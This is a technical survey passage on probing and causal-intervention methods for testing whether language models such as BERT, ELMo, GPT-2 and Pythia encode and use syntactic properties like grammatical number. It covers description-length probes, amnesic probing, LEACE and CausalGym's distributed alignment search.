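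For dependency labels, BERT improved on fastText in every language. The largest gain was in English, where the remaining uncertainty fell by more than half, from 1.00 bits with fastText to 0.45 with BERT. Pimentel and colleagues described the gains, at most 12%, as modest, but they measured them against the total uncertainty, most of which the words alone resolve.

The main reply is that ease of extraction matters. The proof allows a probe of any size with unlimited training data, whereas the later parts of a model have limited capacity. An attention head, for example, reads the residual stream through linear maps into a small space, so information that only a large parser could recover would be useless to it. A simple probe is a rough stand-in for such components, so a claim that a model encodes a property needs to specify the kind of probe. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT might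 make syntax easier to extract, and they called for a rigorous definition of ease but did not propose one.

### Description length as a measure of ease

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure based on data compression. Suppose that a sender has a set of hidden states and their labels, and a receiver has only the hidden states. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe helps, because a label to which it assigns probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at 0.9. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the message must cover its cost too:

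description length = cost of the probe + cost of the labels given the probe

Voita and Titov calculated this length in two ways. The variational code includes a cost for the probe's weights, and training removes units that do not save enough bits to justify their cost. The online code has no explicit cost for weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and both sides train the same probe on them. They use this probe to encode the next block of labels, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have been sent. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

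online length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code is short if a few examples are enough to learn the property.

They applied the method to Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags, using a probe with two hidden layers. The last two columns give the online code in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
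|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the starting vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but their code was about 1.7 times as long. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. The pruned probes were also smaller for the real tags. For layer 1, the real tags needed 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in the two hidden layers, while the random tags needed 272 and 260.

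Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. For dependency labels, a probe on ELMo's first layer was 94.0% accurate, compared with 90.3% when the weights above the starting vectors were random. The online code was 74,000 bits long for the trained network and 106,000 for the random one. Voita and Titov found that their two codes generally agreed, but for coreference in ELMo's second layer, the variational code was slightly longer for the trained network than for the random one (56,800 bits against 54,300), while the online code was shorter (55,000 against 65,000).

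*Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a related approach, arguing that researchers should assess probes on both accuracy and simplicity because each is easy to game alone.

A short code means that the hidden states have a strong regularity that a probe can use, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a critical review of the method, cites some evidence of a connection between code length and the model's behavior. Lovering and colleagues (2021) found that the easier a property was to extract by this measure, the more a model's predictions tended to be consistent with it, though this is still only a correlation.

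### Sentences made of nonsense words

Even when a probe extracts information easily, it may be relying on word meaning rather than syntax. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", someone who knew only the words' meanings could guess that "keys" goes with "rust", because metal rusts. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested whether syntactic probes depend on such clues.

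In the test sentences of an English Universal Dependencies treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words of the same grammatical type, wherever they had one that fitted. Our example might become "The plovs to the drint smake". The endings and the small grammatical words remain, so the correct tree is the same. They trained the probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on both the original and the altered test sentences, using the large versions of BERT, its variant RoBERTa, and GPT-2.

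Every model scored lower on the nonsense sentences. With a probe trained to produce the correct tree directly, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used only fastText vectors and word positions. The structural probe, which predicts distances in the tree, kept much less of its advantage. For BERT, its lead in rank correlation over a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for each sentence length fell from 0.078 to 0.037. For GPT-2, the correlation fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

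Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes had learned from ordinary sentences, where meaning and structure go together, and might have found purely syntactic information if they had been trained on nonsense sentences. There were too few invented words to train them that way. Invented words are also unusual input for the models, which may make their hidden states less orderly.

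Strong simple baselines are a problem on ordinary text as well. If we ignore the direction and label of each link, a sentence of n words has nⁿ⁻² possible trees, or 1,296 for our six-word example. Some of these trees are much more common than others, and a probe can score higher by predicting the common ones. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without directions and labels, but over a billion with them.

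### Properties that a model does not need

A probe might pass all these tests and still find something the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, created this situation deliberately. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network tell the three answers apart. They made similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

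They then probed the networks' sentence vectors for the property that had been constant. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of the unrestricted data. These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, with guessing at 50%:

| Property | Property varied in training (%) | Property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
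| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probe's scores hardly changed when the property was useless for the task. The probe could not have got these scores by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started the same network from random word vectors and trained it on the full dataset, probe accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for tense and from 76.5% to 67.7% for subject number. The lower scores are still well above guessing. In artificial tasks, networks encoded a property even when it appeared in the data as random noise.

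The control datasets were not perfectly uniform, because the automatic rules used to select sentences agreed with the standard labels for tense, subject number and object number only 88% to 89% of the time. The networks were also small and built for a single task, and the simplest just added up a sentence's word vectors. A language model does need number to predict verbs, so one can't assume that it encodes subject number without using it. But the experiment shows that a property can be decoded from a network that doesn't need it. To find out whether a particular model uses a property, researchers can erase it from the hidden states and see whether the output changes.

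### The choice of annotation scheme

Probes also reflect the decisions of the linguists who labelled the data. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of drawing dependency trees. Universal Dependencies (UD) prioritizes links between content words, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) gives more prominence to function words such as prepositions and auxiliaries.

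The difference affects number agreement, the central example. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", UD makes "rusty" the root, and both "keys" and "are" depend on it. SUD makes "are" the root, with "keys" directly below it. The subject and the verb that agrees with it are two links apart under UD and one under SUD, so a structural probe trained on UD learns to place them farther apart than a probe trained on SUD does.

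Kulmizev and colleagues combined Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes to extract directed trees from a multilingual BERT and from ELMo models in 13 languages. On average, the probes recovered Universal Dependencies (UD) trees more accurately than Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) trees. In BERT, the difference was 3 percentage points at layer 7 and 4 points for a weighted mix of all layers. The difference exceeded 10 points for Italian and Japanese. In Basque, Turkish and, less clearly, Finnish, some layers fitted SUD better.

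To test whether SUD trees are simply harder to predict, Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on both schemes and found almost equal accuracy, 89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD. However, the advantage for UD was related to tree shape. SUD trees are taller, averaging 5.91 links in height compared with 4.20 for UD, so part of this advantage may reflect which shapes the structural probe fits best.

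The comparison leads to a broader objection that a probe can find only the categories researchers chose beforehand. Both schemes yielded partly correct trees, but neither result shows that the model represents syntax in that scheme's terms. If a model divided words into classes that no linguist had proposed, a part-of-speech probe would measure how well the standard tags can be predicted from those classes without revealing the classes themselves.

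### Predicting hidden states from linguistic features

More recently, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual decoding probe. In *Beyond Decodability*, they try to reconstruct the hidden state from linguistic features, and they call this an encoding probe.

For BERT, they used two groups of features. The syntactic group contained each word's part of speech and dependency label, its depth in the tree, the depth of the whole tree, the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. The lexical group consisted of fastText vectors. A linear regression predicted the hidden state from all the features, and the score was the share of variation in the hidden states left unexplained:

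unexplained variance = 1 − R²

Shen and colleagues then removed one group, refitted the regression and measured how much the unexplained share increased. As an invented example, suppose all the features together leave 40% unexplained, and that this rises to 45% without syntax and to 60% without the lexical features. The increases, 5 percentage points for syntax and 20 for the lexical features, measure what each group explains that the other cannot. Neither figure includes anything that both groups can explain.

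In BERT, and in two versions of the speech model wav2vec2, removing either group of features increased the unexplained share, and removing the lexical features increased it more. Shen and colleagues concluded that word identity cannot fully explain the models' encoding of syntax. Their method addresses the problem that motivates control tasks, but it doesn't use random labels. Their syntactic group includes word position and sentence length, so some of its contribution may have little to do with grammar. The lexical vectors are also much richer than a few grammatical labels, and Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking feature groups because of differences like this.

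The method also puts different properties on a common scale, which decoding scores do not. In the basic wav2vec2 model, decoding probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But removing the phonetic features damaged the reconstruction more than removing the speaker's identity did, so a property can be easy to decode and still account for little of the variation in a hidden state.

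Researchers still have to choose the features in advance, but the unexplained variance gives an estimate of how much those features miss. It does not identify what is missing, and some of it may come from nonlinear effects of features already on the list. A feature's large contribution to the hidden state is also not evidence that the model uses it. The prediction of "is" or "are" in a later layer could depend on a direction that accounts for very little of the variation, and an encoding probe would not detect this because it changes nothing inside the model.

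## Removing or changing an encoded property

Experiments that erase or change a property in the hidden states combine methods used to study the two questions. Researchers first need a probe to find the property, as in studies of encoding. After erasing or changing it, they measure the model's output, as in studies of algorithms.

### Correcting the stored number of a subject

An early experiment of this kind used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from word to word. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to predict the number of a sentence's verb from the network's internal states. When the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were often already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. The network seemed to have stored the number badly from the start, so they tried to correct it there:

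1. They paused the network after the subject and applied the probes to its hidden state and memory.
2. They compared each prediction with the correct number and calculated the gradient of the error, which shows how to change the state to reduce the error fastest.
3. They moved the state a small step in that direction and let the network process the rest of the sentence.

For a logistic probe with the usual loss, the corrected state is

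h′ = h − η(p − y)w

where w is the probe's weight vector, p is the probability it gives to "plural", y is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and η is the step size, here 0.5. The more wrong the probe is, the further the state moves along w.

The correction raised the LSTM's accuracy on an agreement test from 78.1% to 85.4% for ordinary sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% for versions with randomly substituted content words. The first gain amounts to only three of 41 sentences, and the second to about 18 of 369. The correction barely affected how well the network predicted text in general. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that the probes had picked up features that the LSTM uses. Because the researchers had supplied the right answer, the gains show only that the stored grammatical number influences the verb.

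### Amnesic probing

If a model relies on a property, removing it should make the model's predictions worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT-base in four steps:

1. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states.
2. They projected the hidden states onto the directions that the probe cannot read.
3. They trained a new probe on the projected states and repeated the projection, until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
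4. They passed the projected states to the rest of the model and measured the change in word prediction.

Steps 1 to 3 are called iterative nullspace projection. For a probe with a single weight vector w, each projection is

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

Suppose each hidden state consists of two numbers and the probe has w = (1, 1), so it predicts "plural" when they add up to more than zero.

| Noun | Hidden state | Probe's score | After projection |
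|---|---|---|---|
| key | (−1, −3) | −4 | (1, −1) |
| keys | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, −1) |
| cabinet | (−3, −1) | −4 | (−1, 1) |
| cabinets | (1, 3) | 4 | (−1, 1) |

For "keys", w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so the projection subtracts (2, 2). Afterwards "key" and "keys" have the same state, so no probe can distinguish them. Both still differ from "cabinet". One round is enough here, but in BERT every round can remove 41 directions for a property with 41 labels.

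The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. All figures except the number of directions are percentages. Before the removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly because it could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Directions removed (of 768) | Always guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
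| Dependency labels | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column is a control. Removing hundreds of directions would damage any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The targeted removal is evidence that the model uses a property only if it lowers accuracy more than the random removal does. For the 12 parts of speech, the targeted removal lowered accuracy by 32 points and the random one by about 4. For dependency labels, both removals left little of the hidden state. When the researchers masked the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context, the targeted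 and random removals for dependency labels gave the same accuracy, 4.7%.

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to these effects. Dependency labels were the hardest property to probe, yet removing them did the most damage. Removing the phrase boundaries did none, although probes found them far more often than guessing would. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and effect was close to zero (p = 0.871), but six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The number of directions removed also ranged from 22 to 738, which makes the effects hard to compare, so Elazar and colleagues declined to rank the properties by importance. BERT may also have used the phrase boundaries before the last layer, since removing them when words were masked had its largest effect in layers 5 to 7.

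Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT most on function words. After the 12-tag removal, its accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often predicted a content word in place of a function word, for example "rotate" instead of "and".

When the words were visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points, even though probes could detect it at every layer. This does not match the pipeline that Tenney and colleagues had proposed, in which parts of speech come early.

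### Where BERT uses the subject's number

Predicting words draws on many properties at once, so a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. Choosing between "is" and "are" depends specifically on grammatical number. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used the same kind of projection to erase number at a single word, either the subject or the masked verb. They then measured how often BERT preferred the correct verb form in sentences from Wikipedia.

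| Layer | Loss of accuracy, number erased at the subject (points) | Loss of accuracy, number erased at the masked verb (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing random directions caused losses of at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point elsewhere. The targeted losses follow the order that the three-step account of "The keys to the cabinet are" predicts. Number matters at the subject in the early layers and at the verb position in the late ones. Yet a probe could decode number at the subject in every layer, including layers 9 to 12, where erasing it changed nothing.

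BERT also encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Lasri and colleagues found that accuracy did not fall when they removed directions learned from nouns at the masked verb, or directions learned from verbs at the subject. This result is also a check on the method, because a projection that just damaged the hidden state would have reduced accuracy in both places.

Lasri and colleagues blocked attention over ranges of layers to find how information travels from the subject to the masked verb. Preventing the masked verb from attending to the subject lowered performance by about 10 points, while preventing every word from attending to it lowered performance by up to 40. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb position through other words.

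Josef Klafka and Allyson Ettinger found in 2020 that probes could recover the subject's number from the representation of any word in a simple sentence. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023), in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, asked which of these copies BERT uses. Their sentences all followed the pattern of "This short boy definitely admires the firefighter". In most layers, probes could recover from the representation of "firefighter" alone whether the subject was "boy" or "boys".

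They masked the verb and changed one word's hidden state at one layer, in two ways. The reflection intervention moves the state to the mirror-image point on the other side of the probe's decision boundary. The interchange intervention replaces it with the state of the corresponding word in "These short boys definitely admire the firefighter". They then measured how much probability BERT gave to verbs with the wrong number.

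Interchanges had a large effect at the subject in early layers and at the masked verb in late layers. The effect at "this" was slightly smaller and appeared in the same layers as the effect at the subject. Interchanges at the adjective, the object or the object's article had no effect. Hanna and colleagues concluded that BERT uses number stored at the subject and at words that agree with it. The adverb was a small exception, where an interchange changed the probability by about 0.05 at layers 9 and 10.

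Neither probe accuracy nor description length could have predicted which copies of the number information BERT uses. Accuracy was high for both used and unused copies, and description length did not distinguish the masked verb from words whose copies BERT ignores. The distilled models, which are smaller versions trained to imitate the originals, also encoded number in places where they did not use it.

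This seems to conflict with the finding that information about number passes mostly through intermediate words. But Hanna and colleagues changed only one word at a time, and if several words each carry a copy of that information, changing one leaves the others intact. Their sentences were also short and artificial, while those from Wikipedia varied in length and structure.

### Reversing a property

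If a model uses its encoding of grammatical number, erasing that encoding should cause more mistakes, and reversing it should cause specific mistakes. A specific pattern of mistakes is less likely to arise by accident than a general increase.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to relative clauses, which modify nouns. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the relative clause is "the officers love". To choose "is", a model has to treat the verb as outside that clause, where it agrees with "skater". If it treated the verb as inside the clause, it should choose "are" to match "officers".

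They used repeated projections to find eight directions in BERT's hidden states that separate words inside a relative clause from words outside it. The training sentences used only past-tense verbs, to keep agreement information out of these directions. At the masked verb, they set the component along each direction to the "inside" or "outside" side and multiplied its size by four. They left the rest of the state unchanged.

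Marking the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong form by up to 14 percentage points, from an average of 8%. Marking it as outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points, but there was little error to correct. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, the same change lowered the probability by up to 16 points. Neither change had a significant effect when the two nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Ten sets of random directions produced very small effects that did not follow the predicted pattern.

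The effect appeared only in layers 5 to 8 of BERT-base, although probes could find the clause boundaries in every layer. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT's encoding of the boundary is partly shared between types.

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, obtained a much larger effect by reversing number itself. They found up to eight perpendicular directions b(j) that carry the subject's number, measured the state's coordinate λ(j) along each, and computed

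h′ = h − α Σ λ(j) b(j)

Setting α to 1 erases the property, and setting it to 2 reverses it. In the two-dimensional example, α = 2 subtracts (4, 4) from "keys" and gives (−1, −3), which is the state of "key".

BERT originally chose the correct verb in 91.7% of Hao and Linzen's test sentences. After they reversed number at every word in layer 8, using the strongest setting they tried (α = 5), it chose the wrong verb in 84.6%. They obtained similar results with 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights. Earlier interventions of this kind had mostly left the model's choices intact, and those by Ravfogel and colleagues produced changes of at most 35 points.

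Where BERT encoded the subject's number depended on the sentence. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the subject is singular, and reversing its number in any of layers 0 to 6 made BERT wrong almost every time. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows it. Reversing number at "author", or at both "author" and "admires", had no effect in this sentence because BERT had spread the information to other positions as well.

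### When an intervention misleads

A probe may rely on features that merely correlate with the property, and a projection based on that probe then removes those features too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the property alone would give a linear probe perfect accuracy.

Suppose that, of the four nouns above, the probe's training text contains only "keys", at (3, 1), and "cabinet", at (−3, −1). A probe with w = (1, 1) would separate them perfectly, but one trained to maximise the distance to the decision boundary would have w = (3, 1), which increases that distance from 2.83 to 3.16. Projecting that direction away sends both nouns to (0, 0). Suppose also that a later component identifies the noun by checking whether the first coordinate is larger than the second. The first coordinate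 minus the second is 2 for both "key" and "keys" and −2 for both "cabinet" and "cabinets", so the component ignores grammatical number. After the projection, it can no longer tell "keys" from "cabinet", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it had been using number.

Kumar and colleagues produced such false positives in trained networks. Much as Ravichander and colleagues had done, they trained classifiers on data in which a property never varied, so the classifiers could not benefit from using it. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the property was the presence of words such as "never". When that property was correlated with the answer in the probe's training data, repeated projection eventually lowered the classifier's accuracy to chance. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property.

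The random-direction control shows that the number of removed directions does not fully explain the loss, but a probe's directions can still matter more than random ones because of the features that accompany the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore added a second control, in which they gave the model the correct label for each word and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so the projection for dependency labels had removed other information too. With masked words, accuracy on the 12-tag version rose to 66%, above the original 57%, because the supplied label added information about the hidden word that BERT had lacked. This added information can compensate for unrelated damage, so even a full recovery does not show that the projection removed only the labels.

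Another reply is to remove fewer directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two newer methods. Mean projection removes, for each label, the direction from the average state of all other words to the average state of words with that label. LEACE, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, provably removes all linear information about the property. Both methods needed 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three properties in the table below, while repeated projection needed 779, 765 and 240. The table gives the percentage of words correct after removal, with the random control in brackets.

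| Property | Repeated projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this replication, repeated projection failed the random control for two of the three properties, while the newer methods passed it for all three. The evidence that BERT uses these properties is therefore better than it was in 2020, but the effects are much smaller. Removing dependency labels with LEACE causes a loss of 7 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reported a single run and could not obtain the data for the other three properties.

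Researchers can also prevent some accidental correlations when they choose the probe's training data. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same words inside and outside relative clauses, so a probe could not succeed by recognising particular words.

Finding no effect is harder to interpret. All these methods target linear encodings, and a model may use nonlinear traces that a projection leaves behind. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The researcher may also look in the wrong part of the hidden state. Hao and Linzen found no effect in layers 10 to 12 with directions learned at the subject, but with directions learned at the verb position, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. Hanna and colleagues saw almost no effect from reflection at the subject, although the interchange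 had a large effect there.

Like ablation, these interventions can push a model into states that it never reaches by itself. With α = 5, the formula for reversing number moves "keys" to (−7, −9), far beyond "key" at (−1, −3). But two of Hao and Linzen's results make it unlikely that they had simply damaged the model. A damaged model should choose between "is" and "are" at random and be right about half the time, whereas BERT was wrong 84.6% of the time. Applying the same change to words other than nouns and verbs did not impair BERT's predictions of those words, while a change along eight random directions increased its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, about 53-fold.

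An interchange intervention replaces the hidden state at a word with one the model computed for another sentence, so the new values at that word are not artificial. But swapping the whole hidden state transfers everything that differs between the two sentences. Distributed alignment search swaps only the part of the state that lies along a learned direction.

### What remains unknown after a positive result

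As with Network B, a reversal does not show how BERT identified the subject, even if it works perfectly and BERT writes "is" after every plural subject. In Hao and Linzen's examples, the subject is always the first noun, so BERT could have copied that noun's number.

The experiment on relative clauses goes further because it changes information that BERT uses to select the noun. It shows that the choice of verb depends partly on whether BERT represents the verb as inside the clause. It does not show how BERT detects the clause boundary or combines it with the grammatical number of each noun.

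These experiments also change a hidden state without identifying which components use it. Many attention heads and neurons in the following layers receive the altered state, and any of them could pass on the effect. When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to the subject, they blocked all 12 heads in a layer together, and they noted that finding each head's contribution would require testing the heads individually. Studies of single heads and neurons address this limitation.

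## How grammar test sets were rebuilt for circuit analysis

To find out which attention heads and neurons carry a subject's number to the verb, researchers need hundreds of sentence pairs that differ in that number and as little else as possible. Computational linguists had already written large collections of closely matched sentences and used them to test what models output, but researchers who wanted to intervene inside the models had to change the format.

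### What the test sets originally measured

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the feature under study, such as "The keys to the cabinet are rusty" and "The keys to the cabinet is rusty". In targeted syntactic evaluation, a researcher computes the probability a language model gives each sentence and counts the model as correct if the grammatical one is more probable. The test doesn't require a probe or access to hidden states.

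*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to a 2016 study by Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg, who took English sentences from Wikipedia and switched the verb between singular and plural. The models of the time struggled when the verb was far from its subject or when attractors came between the two. In 2018, Rebecca Marvin and Linzen generated sentences from a hand-written grammar, which let them put phrases and whole clauses between subject and verb.

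Two broader English collections followed in 2020. BLiMP, by Alex Warstadt and colleagues, has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs each, on phenomena in syntax, morphology and semantics. A program generated the pairs by filling templates with words from a vocabulary. SyntaxGym, by Jon Gauthier and colleagues, has far fewer sentences but divides each one into labelled regions, such as the subject, the preposition and the main verb. Its tests compare the model's surprisal at one region between versions of a sentence. A word's surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.5 gives a surprisal of 1 bit and a probability of 0.1 gives about 3.3 bits.

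Each SyntaxGym test suite covers one grammatical feature. In the suite for agreement across a prepositional phrase, every item has four versions:

| Text before the verb | Verb | Grammatical? |
|---|---|---|
| The author near the senators | is | yes |
| The author near the senators | are | no |
| The authors near the senator | is | no |
| The authors near the senator | are | yes |

A model passes if "is" has lower surprisal than "are" after "The author near the senators" and the reverse holds after "The authors near the senator". The second noun is always an attractor, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail both comparisons.

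### Why the original pairs do not work for interventions

The grammar test sets had much of what an interchange intervention requires. Linguists had identified the feature that controls the output, the sentences in each pair matched almost word for word, and researchers could score the result by comparing the probabilities of two words. But the two sentences in each original pair are identical up to the verb. When a GPT-type model predicts the word after "The author near the senators", its hidden states are the same whether the test sentence continues with "is" or "are", so copying a hidden state from one run to the other would change nothing.

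In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) converted SyntaxGym into a format that allows such swaps. They wanted pairs in which both sentences are grammatical and the difference comes before the predicted word. They also needed more data, because SyntaxGym's suites have fewer than 50 items each, too few to train a method and test it on separate examples. They chose SyntaxGym over the larger BLiMP because SyntaxGym's regions made the conversion easy.

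### How CausalGym converts an item

The conversion has four steps:

1. Arora and colleagues keep the two grammatical versions of an item and discard the ungrammatical ones.
2. They cut each sentence off before the word that depends on the feature. That word becomes the expected output.
3. They turn the aligned regions into slots of a template and collect the options for each slot from all the items in the suite. They remove options by hand if these would produce doubtful sentences.
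4. To generate a pair, they draw an option of one type, such as a singular subject, for the first sentence and an option of the other type for the second. They fill each remaining slot once and use the same words in both sentences.

The item above becomes:

| Input | Expected next word |
|---|---|
| The author near the senators | is |
| The authors near the senators | are |

"Senators" is now plural in both sentences, so it is an attractor only in the first. The pair still distinguishes the two strategies, because a model that followed the nearest noun would predict "are" both times.

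Recombining the words in the slots produces many more sentences. For example, if a suite had 20 items and each supplied one subject, one preposition and one second noun, the template could produce 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 pairs.

SyntaxGym originally had 33 suites. Arora and colleagues dropped the two on centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another, because they could not generate paired grammatical sentences from them. They merged six suites on gendered reflexives ("himself" and "herself") into three. They also added a task on choosing "he" or "she", which brought the total to 29 tasks.

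### Swapping one direction of a hidden state

CausalGym does not swap whole hidden states. It uses a one-dimensional interchange intervention, which changes only the component along a chosen direction. If b is the base input, s is the source input and a is a vector of length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h(b) + (a·h(s) − a·h(b)) a

The nouns from the earlier projection example show the difference. "Key" was at (−1, −3), "keys" at (3, 1) and "cabinets" at (1, 3), and grammatical number lay along the direction (1, 1). Scaled to length 1, this direction is a = (1, 1)/√2. With "key" as the base and "cabinets" as the source, the formula adds (4, 4) to "key" and gives (3, 1), the state of "keys". The intervention copies the plural from "cabinets" but not the noun. A full swap would have given (1, 3), the state of "cabinets".

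The remaining problem is how to find a. Distributed alignment search (DAS), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, learns it from the model's output. The method starts from a random direction, keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts a until the intervention makes the model predict the source's next word, y(s), as confidently as possible:

minimise over a: − Σ log p′(y(s) | b, s)

Here *p′* is the probability after the intervention, and the sum runs over the training pairs. A linear probe's weight vector can also serve as *a*, but the probe's training doesn't depend on what the model does next.

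Arora and colleagues measure the effect with a log odds-ratio:

log odds-ratio = log [ p(y(b) | b) / p(y(s) | b) × p′(y(s) | b, s) / p′(y(b) | b, s) ]

The first fraction is the probability of the base's next word, y(b), divided by that of the source's word in the unchanged model. The second is the reverse ratio after the intervention. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.4 and "are" 0.1 after "The author near the senators", and the intervention swaps the two values. The result is log(4 × 4), about 2.8 with natural logarithms. An intervention with no effect scores 0. The measure equals the change in the difference between the two words' logits, which Rai and colleagues had recommended for interventions in general.

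### DAS and probes on the Pythia models

Arora and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing the direction on nine Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. The models' own accuracy on the tasks rose with size, from 62% to 89% on average.

For each task, the researchers used 400 pairs for training and 100 others for testing. They looked for a direction in every layer at the last token of each region, which let them handle regions with different numbers of tokens. They then took the best region's score in each layer and averaged these scores across layers. They reasoned that the feature must be somewhere in the residual stream at every layer to reach the output, so a good method should find it in every layer. Using only the best region may still understate the effect when several positions hold copies of the feature.

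These are the results for the model with 1 billion parameters, averaged over the 29 tasks:

| Method | How it chooses the direction | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Strongest effect on the output | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | Best separation of the two classes | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | From one class average to the other | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| k-means | Between the centres of two clusters found without labels | 2.13 | 1.85 |
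| Principal component analysis | Greatest variation in the hidden states | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Difference in means, adjusted for variation within the classes | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Random direction | Chance | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With natural logarithms, a score of 3.66 means that the intervention multiplies the odds in favour of the source's word by about 39, and a score of 10.74 means that it multiplies them by about 46,000. The probe's result bears on whether models use the grammatical information they encode. Its direction was trained only to predict a grammatical feature, yet swapping the hidden state along it usually changed the output as expected, while swapping along a random direction had almost no effect.

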